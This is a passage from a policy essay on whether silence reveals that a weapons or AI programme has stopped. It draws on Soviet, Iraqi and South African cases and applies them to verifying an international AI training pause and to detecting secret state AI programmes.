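Accounts differ on how much Flyorov's reasoning mattered. Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, recalled his letters as one of the essential factors in the Soviet decision to start a bomb programme. According to the museum's biography, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him, and the historian German Goncharov wrote in 2000 that published versions of the letters were distorted.

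Soviet intelligence also had much better evidence than silence, having obtained a British government committee's report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits such reports with drawing the Kremlin's attention to its own nuclear scientists. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, both the scientists and the intelligence prompted Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. Even then, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, worried that the British material was planted.

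No one could have worked out from the missing papers how large the American project was or how far it had got. The return of publications did not mean that the project had stopped, either. The Army relaxed its secrecy rules in 1946 only where it thought national security allowed, and the United States went on building bombs.

### Three weapons programmes that said they had stopped

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes this history. A country that had complied would have said just as little about its weapons, so outsiders could not tell from Soviet silence whether the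 programme had stopped.

Many Soviet officials also misread the silence. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but they assumed that the Americans were lying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed this as well, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no active weapons programme.

Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme from an accident and from people who had worked in it. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the programme's Biopreparat network, defected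 to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

Iraq had the opposite problem. It had given up most of its weapons but could not prove it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest and kept few usable records. It also hid its biological programme until 1995, passing off the main production plant as an animal-feed factory. Inspectors demolished the plant in 1996.

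In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq claimed to have destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but had offered no convincing evidence. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed.

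Iraq had by then let the inspectors back in, and they made more than 700 visits in under four months. But finding a building empty couldn't show what had happened to anthrax that someone poured away 12 years earlier. Blix thought the remaining questions would take months to settle, but he didn't get that time. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to deter Iran, so he may also have wanted some doubt to remain. A state can therefore gain from being disbelieved, which makes its silence even harder to interpret.

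South Africa also dismantled its weapons in secret, but it was able to prove that it had done so. It had built six atomic bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk closed the programme in 1990, technicians melted down the bombs' uranium, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began inspecting South Africa's nuclear material in 1991 and, after de Klerk's speech, also examined the weapons programme. Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos of the IAEA described the work in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995). The inspectors compared the uranium that went into the enrichment plant with what came out as product and waste, and at first the amounts did not match. After studying the plant's operating records, they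 concluded that the amount South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have made. They also watched workers make the country's underground test shafts unusable.

South Africa had destroyed most of its bomb designs, but that did little harm, because the uranium and the records of its production survived.

| Case | Had the subject been open? | Records | Access for outsiders | What outsiders could conclude |
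|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fission research, 1942 | Yes | Secret | None, apart from spies | A secret project was likely |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | No | Secret | None until 1991 | Very little until the accident and the defector |
| Iraq after 1991 | No | Few usable ones | Repeated inspections, cut short in 2003 | Neither a stop nor a continuing programme |
| South Africa after 1990 | No | Uranium production records | Broad | The programme had stopped |

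Silence was informative only in the fission case, where it followed a period of openness. In the other three cases, secrecy was normal, so nothing could be inferred from its continuation. A stop was hard to confirm without both records and access. Iraq eventually offered access without the records, and its denials did not convince the governments that invaded it.

A state that might want to prove it had paused an AI programme should start keeping records long before the pause. It would need a complete list of its chips, logs of what they had computed, and checkpoints with reliable dates. These records would be more useful than a public statement, and the state could keep them secret until it decided to let inspectors in.

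### Is a training run easier to hide than a missile silo?

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that checking an AI pause would be much harder than checking most arms control treaties. They write that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the inputs to training have many other uses, and that a developer who kept going while others paused could take the lead. Even detecting a violation, which they call a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be unusually difficult.

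Favaro and Clark's example of successful verification is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored factory gates for years afterwards. Favaro and Clark note that such arrangements took decades to build, and think AI is moving too fast to allow that much time.

The comparison with silos holds better for the training run than for the building that houses it. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 150 megawatts and is at least as easy to photograph as a silo. But a silo has only one purpose, so a photograph provides most of the evidence needed, while a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model, serving users or forecasting the weather.

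Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI in this respect, since the equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. But a chip retains no trace of a past training run unless someone logged it, whereas IAEA inspectors in South Africa could still measure the uranium after the programme had ended.

Anthropic has a stake in the question. Geo News (2026) reported that critics in the industry and the White House see its warnings as a strategy for slowing rivals. But researchers who don't sell models mostly agree with Anthropic on this point. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state can't reliably learn the details of another state's computing without that state's cooperation. Satellites and spies can show only the broad outline of an effort, such as how much a country is investing in chips and power.

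Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about verification that both sides agree to. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort, even though they assume that states can spread a large training run across many small sites at little cost. Under one scheme, states would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate facility, checked by both sides, for analysing sensitive records without revealing them.

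The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, says in its *Summary* of the methods that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately. Data centres could also log their work for later auditing, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it on hardware that both sides trusted. Chips that report their own location or activity would need better protection, because current designs could not withstand tampering by a well-funded state. MIRI expects domestic rules to be easier to verify, because companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign states and less willing to break the law.

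All of this requires states to agree. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) replies that the company's essay never mentions China, which he thinks is unlikely to join a pause. He argues that a pause would be unenforceable without control over the chip supply.

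### Traces a state programme would leave

Without an agreement, outsiders would have to look for signs of a state programme in its spending, purchases, buildings and staff. These signs are better at showing that a programme exists than at showing whether it has stopped.

| Trace | Evidence that a programme exists | Evidence that it has stopped | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Weak to moderate | Very weak | Classify the spending or spread it across other programmes |
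| Chip purchases | Moderate to strong | Almost none | Buy through a company or rent from one |
| Construction and power | Moderate | Weak | Use existing sites, several small ones or a company's data centre |
| Recruitment | Weak to moderate | Weak | Hire through contractors and require secrecy |

Frontier training costs enough to be noticeable in most budgets. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. That is more than a third of the roughly $106 billion the US government appropriated for national and military intelligence in fiscal 2024. A state with no customers to serve would need less, but even half that amount would be hard to hide in the intelligence budget alone.

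However, officials could spread the cost across the much larger defence budget. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, an enormous sum at the time, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. A drop in spending would also lag behind any pause, as it would at a company.

Chip purchases are probably the strongest trace of a state programme, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, and a state programme that wanted 100,000 of the best chips would usually have to buy them from a company TSMC supplies. Someone who knew where every advanced chip had gone could put an upper limit on the size of any secret programme, but that limit would be no better evidence of a pause than a company's chip purchases are.

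Construction has exposed secret programmes before. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, years before South Africa admitted to having bombs. A state AI programme could avoid attention by putting its chips in a company's data centre. A lasting fall in electricity use at a known government site would be some evidence of a pause, provided the state had not moved the work.

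Flyorov's method would work poorly for detecting recruitment into a state programme today. Leading physicists' names vanished from the journals during the war, and readers noticed because those physicists had published regularly. Many of the best AI researchers already work for companies that keep their methods private. If one of them stopped publishing, the most likely explanation would be a job at a company like OpenAI. Departures from universities or well-known open projects would be more revealing, especially if several specialists in the same kind of training disappeared together.

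An observer who found all four traces together would have a strong case that a state programme existed. To find out whether it was still training models, the observer would need an insider, an intercepted document or an inspection.

### State AI programmes in 2026

Governments are already closely involved with frontier AI, though much of the public evidence concerns company models. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Geo News reported that President Trump signed an executive order the same month giving the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release. In these cases the state is using or controlling what companies build. DeepSeek,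 Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese developers Goldstein names as the main competitors, are also companies.

Some governments fund model development directly. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform using the national laboratories' computers and data. A year earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The commission's proposal was much closer to a dedicated frontier programme than the Genesis Mission, whose stated purpose is scientific research.

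Some state-funded developers release their models openly. The government-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon models for anyone to download, and Swiss public universities did the same with Apertus in 2025. Falcon and Apertus both trailed the strongest company models of their time, and their developers wanted people to use them.

None of this shows whether any government is secretly training a frontier model. The absence of public reports is weak evidence against a secret programme, since even a large one might stay hidden for years. The limited supply of computing power is better evidence. Private companies hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the figure from Hatheway given earlier, and public research institutions use part of the rest. A secret programme that matched the largest companies would need a noticeable share of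 what remained, unless it ran on a company's chips.

### Where companies and states overlap

When a state buys its models from companies, the companies' release records and estimates of their internal leads are also evidence of what the state has. An American agency whose best model comes from Anthropic might get a model before the public does, or a version with fewer restrictions, but it can't have a stronger one than Anthropic has built. This would stop being true if the government began training its own models or used Anthropic's models to build stronger ones.

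A state can also expose a secret programme by using what it builds. Foreign analysts discovered Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, in 2010 after it had spread to computers outside its target. A secret AI model that found new software flaws or ran cyberattacks could leave similar evidence for its victims to find. That evidence would show that the state had a capable model by a certain date, much as OpenAI's mathematical proofs did for its unreleased model, but not that the state was still training a better one. Victims might also be unable to tell whether the state had built the model or bought it.

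Some companies show the public little more than a state does. Safe Superintelligence has investors and no products, so its silence isn't a sign that anything unusual has happened. It still differs from a state programme because courts can order it to hand over documents and its staff can leave for a competitor without betraying their country. A state can be more open than a company if it signs an agreement that lets inspectors in.

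Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly release models, do not routinely announce when each training run begins or ends. An observer therefore learns almost as little from Anthropic's silence about training as from a state's silence, although a missing product may still be informative.

Silence would be most revealing if a government took over an AI company. Customers would lose access to its models, its researchers would stop appearing in public, and its regular releases would stop abruptly. As in Flyorov's case, the silence would break an established habit. Other governments could reasonably infer that the state had taken control of the work, but not whether the state was continuing it or had shut it down.
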